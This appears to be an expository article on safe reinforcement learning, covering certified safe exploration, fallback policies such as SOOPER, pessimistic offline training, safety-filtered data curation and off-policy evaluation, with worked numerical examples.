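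In the Mars test, g is minus the tangent of the slope, and the threshold is a slope of 29 degrees, so h = −0.554. The test uses L = 0.08 and λ = 1. At a location with an estimated slope of 20 degrees, g is estimated at −0.364. About 100 measurements nearby reduce the margin of error to 0.10, which gives a lower bound of −0.464. At a distance of 1.1 units from that location, g can be no lower than −0.464 − 0.08 × 1.1 = −0.552. This is above h, so the algorithm can certify that ground without sending the rover there. Step 3 is still necessary because the flat floor of a crater passes the slope test even if the rover could not climb out.

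Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g never falls below h. The proof works outwards from the starting locations. If everything certified so far is safe, the limit L ensures that the next addition is safe too. The agent therefore doesn't always have to try an action to learn whether it is harmful, because untried places resemble the places next to them. But if the terrain contains a cliff steeper than L allows, the algorithm can certify the cliff as safe. If engineers set L very high to be careful, the certified area may hardly grow.

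A simulated rover explored a map of 40 by 40 squares, one sixth of which were unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations. SNO-MDP, an older algorithm that also has a proof of safety, had one while expanding its safe ground. CoLSAFE-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so the first figure cannot be a count of distinct squares and the size of this advantage is unclear.

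### Abstaining, asking and correcting

Liaw and Plaut's agent either commits to a policy it learned earlier or abstains, and it never expands the region where it may commit. The proof assumes that the policy works on the most familiar input, that abstaining is harmless, and that there is a known limit L on how fast the reward changes between similar inputs. The algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the familiar inputs, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the average reward there is clearly negative, then abstains in that cube for good.

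The agent still makes mistakes inside the ball, and the radius only limits how bad they can be. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so the worst mistake loses about 14L. Longer runs allow worse mistakes, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic for every run length T. The method also suits only problems with few measurements in each input. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and very unfamiliar inputs, the bound on total regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where n is the number of measurements. After a million rounds, that comes to 0.01 per round for one measurement and 0.32 for ten.

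Abstaining also has to be harmless. A trading program can skip a trade, but a car at motorway speed cannot safely do nothing. Asking a mentor avoids this problem if the mentor answers in time. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows.

An agent can also act on a corrected version of its own choice. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, first train a model on recorded data to predict how actions change the state. Engineers supply a function h that is positive in safe states, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Before each action runs, a filter alters it as little as possible so that

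h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

With α = 0.2, a robot 10 metres from a wall may come no closer than 8 metres at the next step, then 6.4 metres, and so on, so it never touches the wall. A safety margin accounts for uncertainty in the model's predictions. But if no action satisfies the condition, the filter allows a small breach. The predictions also depend on the quality of the recorded data, which must cover the states the robot will encounter.

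### SOOPER: a learner with a fallback policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which lets a learner try new behaviour and hands control to a fallback policy when the risk becomes too high. The fallback, called a prior, is a cautious policy trained beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data.

The real environment follows some unknown rule f, so that the next state is f(s, a) plus random noise. From all the data so far, SOOPER fits a best prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. It then treats as plausible every model f̃ with

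|f̃(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β × σ(s, a)

where β sets how wide the range is. Suppose the best prediction is that a car will drift 30 centimetres on a bend, with an uncertainty of 5 centimetres and β = 2. Every model that predicts a drift between 20 and 40 centimetres is plausible. As the car collects data, the range narrows.

SOOPER needs a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would cost if it took over. The ideal estimate is the cost under the worst plausible model, but finding that model takes too much computation. SOOPER therefore runs the fallback policy in the best-prediction model and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

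Q(s, a) = E[sum over steps of γᵗ × (cost + λ × uncertainty)]

The sum covers taking action a in state s and then following the fallback policy. If λ is large enough, Q is at least the cost under the worst plausible model.

At each step t, the learner proposes an action and SOOPER computes

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a)

If Φ is below the budget d, the learner's action runs. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over until the end of the episode.

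Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and there is no discounting. The learner proposes cutting a corner. The model predicts that doing so and then handing over to the fallback policy would add 2 to the cost, and the uncertainty charge is 1. Φ is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, so the car cuts the corner, which brings the cost so far to 7. The learner then proposes an unfamiliar skid, with a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty charge of 4. Φ is 7 + 2 + 4 = 13, so the fallback policy takes over. The expected total is still at most 9, because the previous check included the cost of cutting the corner and then handing over immediately. SOOPER approves an action only if handing over at the next step would keep the expected total within the budget. The first step has no previous check, so the fallback policy must fit within the budget on its own.

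The learner trains inside the learned model, where a crash is harmless. A simulated episode stops where the fallback policy would have taken over, and the learner gets a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would still have earned. If a fast line earns 50 before the handover and the fallback policy would add 20, the total is 70, so the learner prefers a line that earns 80 without a handover but not one that earns 60. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where σ is high. Data from those visits narrow the range of plausible models, which lowers the uncertainty charge and makes handovers rarer. CoLSAFE-MDP identifies where it can safely go before it pursues reward, whereas SOOPER does both at once.

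### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the regret, which is the total return lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy, by a quantity of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much information the agent can gain about the environment from its data. In environments that are easy to learn, Γ grows slowly and the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If Γ grows as fast as N^(1/7), the bound grows in proportion to N and no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks.

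The proofs assume that the true rule f lies in the plausible range, and that:

1. The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
2. The environment's rule, the reward and the cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
3. The rule is simple enough, by a known measure, to learn from limited data.
4. The fallback policy stays within the budget under every model that was plausible at the start, and from every state its true expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

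The fourth assumption is the most demanding, and the consequences depend on which half of it fails. If the fallback policy is safe but incurs a higher cost than the best safe policy, SOOPER still stays within the budget, but it may end up with only the best behaviour from which it can safely hand over to the fallback. If the fallback policy breaks the budget, the proof of safety fails at its first step.

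Even when every assumption holds, SOOPER guarantees only that each episode's expected cost stays within the budget. An unlucky episode can still exceed the budget, and the agent could enter a forbidden state. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees for particular states to future work, along with learning from a single run that never resets.

The practical version also departs from the theory by measuring the uncertainty σ as the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same data. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice, but the networks can agree and all be wrong. In states where that happens, the uncertainty penalty would be too low, and the learner would stay in control when it should have handed over.

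### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

In their main comparison, Wendl and colleagues trained a fallback policy for each of five simulated control tasks under altered physics, such as a different pole length, friction or motor strength, and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. They compared it with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard algorithms, CRPO and a primal-dual method, that have no safety guarantee during learning. All four methods started from the same prior policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limits on all five tasks, and its final performance matched or beat that of every other method that kept to the limits.

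This comparison is fair to the other methods, since they also start with a competent policy, but it provides little evidence about learners that start from scratch. The researchers estimated each policy's cost by averaging 128 runs, which is the right way to test a guarantee about averages but doesn't show how bad the worst run was.

In a separate experiment, the fallback policy came entirely from recorded data. The team collected 2 million transitions, each a state, an action and the next state, from a simulated task in which a robot steers past hazards to a goal. They trained a cautious policy on this data, penalizing uncertain predictions, and started every method from that policy. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the others.

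The real-world test used a remote-controlled race car that received new commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior was trained in a simulator based on the car's physics. SOOPER then learned on the car itself, in five repetitions. By the end it earned about twice the prior's reward, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash, and a run within the limit may still have included some contact. A further test used a prior trained on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car, roughly ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on its prior and kept within the limit.

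Other tests isolated what each part contributed. Without the rule that ends simulated episodes at a handover, the learner got no signal that it was triggering the fallback policy, and on two tasks it kept incurring high costs. Another test made the goal smaller, and so harder to find, and gave some learners a hand-written fallback that only braked. A learner that started from the trained prior and braked when in danger stayed within the limit but improved more slowly than SOOPER. Learners that started from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes, even with SOOPER's trained prior as their fallback. The prior therefore helped guide exploration as well as prevent harm.

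### Staying on checked ground, or leaving it

All these guarantees during learning require the agent to have a safe first policy, safe starting locations, a harmless way to abstain, or a fallback policy within the budget before its first real step. Selection among finished policies has the same kind of requirement. SOOPER's fallback policy is effectively a candidate trained offline or in a simulator, and someone has to establish that its expected cost fits the budget. Wendl and colleagues assume this in their proof, but engineers who deploy the method would have to check it.

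Under selection, the agent runs one candidate policy unchanged for a whole episode, while SOOPER lets it leave the checked policy whenever the estimated cost of returning still fits the budget. This freedom helped on the race car, where a selection rule with the simulator-trained prior as its only candidate would have stayed at the prior's reward.

The freedom also adds a way to fail, because SOOPER depends on its fallback policy and on an estimate, revised after every episode, of the safety cost of returning to that policy from places where the car has little or no experience. A selection rule needs no such estimate because it lets the candidate run for the whole episode, but it also cannot intervene if the candidate drifts into an unfamiliar and dangerous state.

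## How offline training keeps a policy close to recorded behaviour

A selection rule leaves a candidate policy in control for a whole episode, so the candidate's training has to keep it out of unfamiliar and dangerous states. An offline algorithm can only favour actions like those the behaviour policy took, because only those have recorded results. The trained policy's safety therefore depends heavily on what the behaviour policy did.

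### Why ordinary value learning fails on a fixed record

The record is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Q-learning, a standard way to learn values, moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The reward and the next state come from the record, but the maximum covers every action possible in s′, including actions that nobody took there. The network estimates values for those actions too, and the record has no results to check them against. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that training uses estimates only for recorded states, so the errors come from unrecorded actions. Unrecorded states become a problem when the policy runs.

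Suppose a machine in state s′ can take action A or action B. The record contains A 100 times, with an average value of 1.0. It never contains B, whose value the network estimates at 1.4. The update uses the maximum value, so it selects B. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous step is 1.26, although the evidence supports only 0.9. One step earlier, the target is 1.13 instead of 0.81. The error spreads backwards to actions that the record covers well, and the policy learns to steer towards s′ in order to take B.

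An online learner would take B and correct its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) observe in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that such errors can even help online, because they lead the agent to collect data where it has little. On a fixed record, they write, the error "will never be corrected".

In tests on a simulated hopping robot, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same time, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. A third agent, trained on a million steps by an expert, also failed. It soon came to prefer actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. The expert data contained no evidence that those actions were worse.

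A high predicted value is poor evidence that a candidate policy is good, because the prediction can be far too high. On three sets of hopping data, Kumar and colleagues compared the value each algorithm predicted for its policy with the return the policy earned. One algorithm used the lowest estimate from several networks, a standard safeguard against overestimation. On one dataset, it still overshot by 26 trillion with two networks and by 885,000 with twenty. In a simulated maze, Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller and poorer, while the real returns stayed low.

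### A penalty for missing data

The UCB rule adds a bonus to actions that the agent has rarely tried. Most offline algorithms do something like the reverse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

penalised value = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ is smaller for actions with more data in the record. For the machine above, let Γ be 0.5/√n for an action that appears n times. For an action that never appears, let Γ be 2, the largest possible error if all values lie between 0 and 2.

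| Action | Times in the record | Estimate | Penalty | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.6 |

A now has the highest estimated value, so the target for the previous step is 0.855, which is slightly too low instead of much too high. If B is really worth 2.0, the learner will never correct its estimate of B.

The size of the penalty also affects which action the policy takes. Suppose a third action, C, appears four times with an average value of 1.1. Its penalty is 0.25, so its penalised estimate is 0.85, and the policy still takes A. If the penalty were 0.1/√n, C would score 1.05 and A 0.99, and the policy would take C. That is the better choice unless C's high average was luck. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar two-action example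 to show how too much pessimism can reverse the true order of the actions.

### Copying, restricting and conservative Q-learning

*SMAC* (2026) sorts most offline methods into three groups. Some train the policy to act as the behaviour policy did, some keep unrecorded actions out of the target, and some lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions.

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded states and actions. It does not estimate values, so it cannot overestimate them. But it ignores the reward, so it copies bad behaviour as faithfully as good. Kumar and colleagues tested it on data for a simulated running robot, using a score on which an expert gets about 100. Cloning scored 107 on expert data and 1.3 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, while their own algorithm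 scored 104.8 and 92.5.

A cloned policy can also reach situations that the recorded data doesn't cover. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, where any recorded episode that touched the lava ended there. The cloned agent failed to reach the key, because actions that each look normal in the data can still lead to a place with no further examples. A pessimistic learner gave the lowest value to episodes that ended early, so it avoided them several steps ahead and reached the key.

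Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the actions instead. One network learns to propose actions like those recorded in similar states, and a second adjusts each proposal within a small range. The policy then takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. Unlike cloning, this method can pick out the better recorded actions. They prove that, with finitely many states and no randomness, a basic version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the record. It can do better by joining parts of different episodes. If one recorded route goes from P through Q to R, and another from S through Q to T, the policy can learn to go from P to T, even though no recorded route does.

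Conservative Q-learning, the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, lets the network consider any action but changes what it learns. It minimises

α × average over recorded states of [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The last term is ordinary value learning. The bracketed part is the penalty, weighted by α. The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest action estimates. Subtracting the average estimate for recorded actions raises the estimates for those actions.

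For the machine with actions A and B, the smooth maximum of 1.0 and 1.4 is 1.91, and the bracket is 0.91. If α is 1, one training step of size 0.5 lowers B from 1.4 to 1.10 and raises A from 1.0 to 1.30. Further steps keep lowering B because no recorded result pulls it back up. The squared error pulls A back towards 1.0. This penalty doesn't require counting how often each action appears or modelling the behaviour policy separately.

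On the three hopping datasets, conservative Q-learning underestimated its policy's return by 7 to 43 points. BEAR, an earlier method that restricts the policy's actions, overestimated by 4 points on one dataset and 1,399 on another. Kumar and colleagues explain that restricting the policy doesn't stop the network from assigning high values to unrecorded actions, and those values can still pull the policy towards those actions.

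Li, Xu and colleagues used this algorithm to train five candidates for each task, each with a different penalty weight. In the hopping task, one candidate failed and four did well, although all five came from the same algorithm and the same record. The choice of weight matters a great deal, so engineers need a way to judge the policies before running any of them.

### What pessimism guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, a policy's learned value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The required α falls as the record grows. They also prove that, with high probability, the finished policy's return is at most a margin ζ below the behaviour policy's. They call this "safe policy improvement", but it does not guarantee that the policy avoids accidents. They leave a rigorous analysis for deep neural networks to future work.

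How good the policy can be depends on how well the record covers the situations that matter. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure this for any policy with a *concentrability coefficient*:

C = largest value, over all states and actions, of (share of the policy's time spent there) ÷ (share of the record collected there)

C is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the record. If a policy spends 10 percent of its time in a situation that makes up 1 percent of the record, C is at least 10. The bound on the error in estimating the policy's return grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded transitions, so C = 10 requires ten times as much data as C = 1 for the same bound. If the policy visits a situation that is not in the record, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

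An algorithm without pessimism needs a small C for every policy it might choose, because it could overrate any of them. That is often impossible. Jiang and Xie describe an environment that branches at every step and never rejoins. With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 routes, and any record has a C of at least that number for one of them. A pessimistic algorithm needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to compete with, because the penalty discourages it from choosing the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the main advantage of pessimism. The theory also requires a network that can represent every target the algorithm might compute. Jiang and Xie stress that being able to represent the correct answer is often not enough.

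*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, in environments with a simple linear structure, no algorithm could do much better with the same data. It describes the learned policy as the "best effort" that the data allow, but that policy may still perform poorly if nothing in the data shows how to do the task well.

### Staying close to the record is safe only if the record is

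These guarantees concern return, and the penalty depends on how little data there is for an action, not on how harmful the action is. A harmful action that appears thousands of times in the record gets almost no penalty. Suppose the self-driving car's reward function subtracts so little for collisions that reckless driving earns a higher return than careful driving. If the car's log contains thousands of reckless days, a pessimistic learner will choose to drive recklessly.

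Li, Misra and colleagues prove that if the record covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays within it, then a sufficiently pessimistic policy will with high probability visit only safe states, even if the reward is wrong. They trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero everywhere, random or the negative of the true ones. On several hopping and walking datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards still learned to stay upright. Recording stopped when the robot fell, so an agent could stay within the record for long only by not falling.

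The effect disappeared where the data did not favour good behaviour. In the data for the running robot, every episode had the same length, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy. These agents also generally did worse on hopping and walking data from a mixture of policies, because an agent can stay within varied data in many ways. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that if recorded behaviour conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right policy.

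The theorem suggests deleting the unsafe data before training. Li, Misra and colleagues tried this on a safety benchmark, removing every transition with a cost and then running ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. In results they call preliminary, the policies did about as well as the best specialised method for each task, and their costs were generally low except on tasks that involve moving in a circle.

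A limit on total cost is harder to enforce this way than a ban on certain states. Suppose the budget is 10 and the record contains two routes through Q, each with a total cost of 9. The route from P to R costs 8 before Q and 1 after it, and the route from S to T costs 1 before Q and 8 after it. A policy that goes from P through Q to T costs 16, although every recorded episode was within budget and every step of the new route appears in the record.

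### Cloning filtered data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured how much the choice of data matters on 15 simulated tasks. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was within a budget of 20 or 25, depending on the task. Policies cloned from the entire record were safe on only 2 tasks, while those cloned from filtered data were safe on 12.

| Task | Budget | Cost, cloning all data | Cost, cloning filtered data | Reward, all data | Reward, filtered data |
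|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 20 | 106 | 3 | 2,596 | 2,124 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 20 | 175 | 1 | 2,876 | 2,499 |
| PointGoal1 (reaching goals past hazards) | 25 | 36.9 | 8.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| Swimmer (swimming) | 20 | 92 | 59 | 120 | 116 |

The filter does not need a cost for every step. It works as follows:

1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one in each pair. A network learns a safety value V for each state, so that the probability of picking the first clip is a logistic function of (sum of V over the first clip − sum of V over the second).
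2. Each recorded episode gets a score, which is the average of V over its states.
3. The labeller judges 200 randomly drawn episodes, answering only whether each went over budget.
4. The method tests whether the episodes with the highest scores are clean enough, starting with the top 15 percent and then adding more. It stops at the first failed test and keeps the last group that passed.
5. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on that group.

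A group counted as "clean enough" if at most 25 percent of it was unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall in the top 15 percent. The group passes if no more than 4 of those 30 went over budget, because a group more than 25 percent unsafe would do this well less than 10 percent of the time. If the first group fails, the method issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. Haroon and Fleming prove that the chance of certifying a group more than 25 percent unsafe is at most 10 percent.

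The method certified the training data on only four of the 15 tasks, so eight of the 12 safe policies came from uncertified data. The certificate doesn't cover the policy, which can be safer or less safe than the data it was trained on. Ant's filtered data were too unsafe to certify, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 1. On Swimmer, only 14.5 percent of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the cloned policy's cost was 59, almost three times the budget. Selecting more episodes reduced that cost to 15.

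Haroon and Fleming also cloned only the episodes that had truly stayed within the budget, but the resulting policies still broke it on three of the 15 tasks. Some of those episodes were only just within the budget, and a clone's small errors can push it over. A policy that stays within the budget on average can also exceed it in some episodes. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming estimated a 22 percent chance that an episode would exceed its budget with the filtered clones, compared with 63 percent with clones of all the data.

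Better data also helped CDT, a more ambitious algorithm that uses a cost for every recorded step and aims at a chosen cost level. CDT exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks even when its target was a fifth of the budget. When trained on the certified selections for four tasks, it stayed within the budget in all 36 runs. But when Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40 percent unsafe episodes, CDT exceeded the budget with at least one selection on every navigation task, while cloning remained safe on 22 of 24 selections. Cloning averages over the data, so a safe majority of episodes can outweigh the unsafe ones, whereas CDT aims for high returns, which often come from the unsafe episodes.

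All the labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost function. Human labellers would make mistakes that the function doesn't, but the method still worked when Haroon and Fleming added artificial errors.

### Who did the exploring

Offline training takes no new actions, but a person or a system took the recorded ones. The robot data that Li, Xu and colleagues used came from an online learner's million steps of trial and error. For the traffic task, they trained an expert online in a simulator, then collected 500,000 samples while it picked a random signal 20 percent of the time, so about 100,000 of the recorded choices were random. Their claim that selection avoids harmful exploration applies only after the candidate policies exist. If they had gathered the same data from a real robot and a real junction, the falls and traffic jams would have happened before selection began.

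The benchmark data that Haroon and Fleming used have a similar origin. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran online learners in simulators under various cost limits and kept a varied selection of their episodes, including ones with high rewards and high costs. This exploration hurt nobody because it was simulated, but the safety of a policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour depends on how accurate the simulator is.

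Offline training avoids new harm when the record is a by-product of work that was going on anyway. Jiang and Xie give the examples of patients, students and users of online services, where logs of normal operation can supply the data. Even if collecting a record involved risk, engineers can reuse it. Li, Xu and colleagues trained five candidate policies on a single run of a million steps, while five online runs of that length would have taken five million steps of trial and error.

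However, records that contain no exploration can be hard to learn from. *D4RL* (Fu, 2020) reports that earlier offline benchmarks used only data from partly trained agents, and that it added data from human demonstrators and hand-written controllers. In four tasks, a simulated robot hand learned from a limited number of human demonstrations. The better of two versions of conservative Q-learning scored 55.8 at turning a pen, 9.9 at opening a door, 4.4 at hammering and 0.35 at moving an object. These tasks are also harder than running or hopping, so the low scores can't be attributed to the data alone.

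A behaviour policy that always does the same thing in a given situation leaves no evidence about the alternatives. Jiang and Xie note that engineers who run systems such as news recommenders therefore often add a small share of random choices so that the logs will be useful later. A hospital that records only its standard treatment can train a policy that departs little from it. If it assigns some patients' treatments at random, it can learn which treatment works better, but some of those patients will receive the worse one.

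## What vetting can establish about a candidate

Offline training on the same data can produce four good hopping policies and a useless one, so engineers need evidence about a candidate before they let it act. Even with that evidence, there is always some chance that they are wrong about it.

### A claim with a confidence level

A useful vetting result is a claim such as "this candidate's average return is at least 100, with 95 percent confidence". *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents a training algorithm that uses claims of this form. Engineers choose a minimum performance ρ and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below ρ with probability at most δ. Engineers can limit harm in the same way by scoring each episode as 1 minus its cost divided by the largest possible cost, so that a minimum average score is also a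 maximum average cost.

The confidence level describes the procedure. With δ = 0.05, engineers who repeated it on 100 fresh records would expect to accept a policy below the limit at most about five times. Like a cost budget, the claim covers only a policy's average performance. It also assumes that the environment where the policy is used behaves like the one that produced the record.

When nobody is allowed to run the candidate policy, claims about how well it would perform have to come from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates this from data that another policy produced.

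### Reweighting recorded episodes

The oldest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the candidate would have been likely to produce and less weight to the others. If π is the candidate and b the behaviour policy, each episode contributes

return × [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

and the average over all episodes is the estimate. Take a task with a single step, where the behaviour policy picked action A in 80 of 100 episodes and earned 1 each time, and picked B in the other 20 and earned 2. The candidate would pick each action half the time. Each A episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each B episode a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is (80 × 0.625 × 1 + 20 × 2.5 × 2)/100 = 1.5, which is what the candidate would earn on average.

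Over many steps the ratios multiply. If the candidate always takes the same action in a given state, an episode counts only if the behaviour policy took the candidate's action at every step. If the two policies agree half the time, a 20-step episode matches completely with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million. In a record of 100,000 episodes, there is a 91 percent chance that none matches, which makes the estimate zero. If one does match, its weight is 1,048,576, and the estimate is about ten times that episode's return. The method is therefore unusable on any single record of that size, even though it gives the right answer when averaged over many possible records.

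If the candidate and the behaviour policy agree 90 percent of the time, about 12 percent of 20-step episodes match completely, so the same record has about 12,000 usable episodes with a weight of 8.2 each. Training a candidate to stay close to the behaviour policy therefore also makes it easier to vet. This advantage fades as episodes get longer. At 90 percent agreement, only about one 200-step episode in 1.4 billion matches completely.

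Importance sampling also requires the probability with which the behaviour policy took each action. Software can log this, but a human driver cannot supply it. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) gives this requirement and the exponential growth in the variance of the estimates as reasons for preferring other methods.

Actions that never appear in the record contribute nothing to the weighted average, which can make safety checks misleading. If engineers average a score that is never negative, the estimate tends to be too low, so a lower limit remains valid. If they average the cost itself, the missing actions count as harmless, and a candidate that takes a disastrous, unrecorded action can look safe. Scoring safety as 1 minus the cost avoids this mistake, because missing actions then count as having the highest possible cost.

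### From an estimate to a lower limit

Rare episodes with enormous weights make it hard to get a trustworthy lower limit from an estimate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, collected 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, and scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316, but in principle one could exceed a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for margins of error, uses the largest possible value, so it put the 95 percent lower limit at −5,831,000, which is useless for an average that has to lie between 0 and 1.

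Their own method caps every weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the true one. With n episodes, the limit is

m − √(2v ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where m is the average of the capped values and v is their variance. With c = 100, the last term is about 0.009. If c were the largest possible value, that term would be about 130,000. A low c shrinks the last term but also cuts off more of the genuine return, so the method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and computes the limit from the rest. In the mountain car test the lower limit was 0.154, close enough to 0.191 to be useful.

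Another test of the method was on advertising, in a simulator built from a large company's website data. A policy chose between two groups of adverts at each of 20 steps. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate about 0.086. It took 2 million recorded episodes to show with 95 percent confidence that the candidate was better. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many in about a week.

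*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that exact confidence limits on a candidate's performance require too much data for areas such as robotics. Bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the record at random, with repeats, and measures how much the estimate varies between them, needs less data. But its limits are approximate, and a disaster that never occurred in the record cannot appear in any of the samples.

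### Learning the candidate's value

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying ratios. It learns values from single transitions, as Q-learning does, but with a different target:

target = r + Q(s′, the candidate's action in s′)

This target uses the estimate for the action the candidate would take, instead of the highest estimate. The method starts at the last step of the episode, where the target is just the reward. It fits a network to those targets, then repeats the process for each earlier step. The value it estimates for the starting state is the candidate's predicted return. The method can learn from an episode whose actions match the candidate's at only a few steps, and it doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

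However, the network still has to estimate the value of actions missing from the record. If engineers train and evaluate the candidate with the same data and similar networks, the evaluation may repeat the error that led the candidate to choose an unrecorded action. The estimates can also grow without limit, and the method's own settings, such as network size, are hard to choose without running the candidate.

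### Choosing the best candidate is as hard as scoring one

Choosing the best candidate may not require an accurate score for each one, but in the worst case it is no easier than estimating those scores, as Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* They call a selection method sound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it picks a candidate whose average return is within ε of the best candidate's.

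One direction of the proof is simple. Given a reliable way to score policies, engineers can estimate the value of each of N candidates to within ε/2, allow each estimate an error probability of δ/N, and pick the candidate with the highest estimate. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

Conversely, engineers can turn any selection method into a scoring method. Suppose they want to know the value V of one policy, and V lies between 0 and 100.

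1. They add a new first step to the environment, with two actions. One ends the episode with a reward r that they choose. The other leads into the original environment.
2. They create two candidates. The first takes the reward r. The second enters the original environment and follows the policy whose value they want to know.
3. They add invented records of the new step to the data, which they can do because they know exactly what the step does.
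4. They run the selection method. If it picks the second candidate, V is at least r, up to a small error. If it picks the first, V is at most r, up to the same error.
5. They set r to the middle of the remaining range and repeat.

After seven rounds, the range has shrunk from 100 points to less than 1. A selection method that needed little data could therefore be used to build a scoring method that also needed little data, but in some environments no such scoring method exists.

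Liu and colleagues describe a task that shows how bad this can be. At each step, only one action leads onwards, and it is the one that the behaviour policy takes least often. Every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The only reward comes at the last step, and its average is either 0.5 or 0.5 − 2ε. With A actions per step, at most one episode in A gets past each step, so at most one in A^(H−1) reaches the last of H steps. Telling the two averages apart takes in the order of 1/ε² such episodes. The total is in the order of

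A^(H−1) / ε² episodes

With 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, off-policy evaluation needs a record of 4⁹ × 100, or about 26 million, episodes. Someone who could run the candidate would need at most 185 episodes to measure its average return to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Off-policy evaluation avoids the risk of running those 185 episodes, but the record it needs in this environment is impractically large.

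### Assumptions that make selection feasible

The bound holds only in the worst case. If all candidates are equally good, for example, any choice is sound, even when nobody could work out their scores. In general, each method needs far less data under certain assumptions:

| Method | What the record must cover | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Every action that a candidate might take | The behaviour policy's probabilities, and short episodes or close agreement |
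| Fitted Q evaluation | The situations that every candidate would reach | A network that can represent each candidate's values |
| Selection by Bellman error | The situations that every candidate and the best possible policy would reach | At least one candidate with nearly optimal value estimates |

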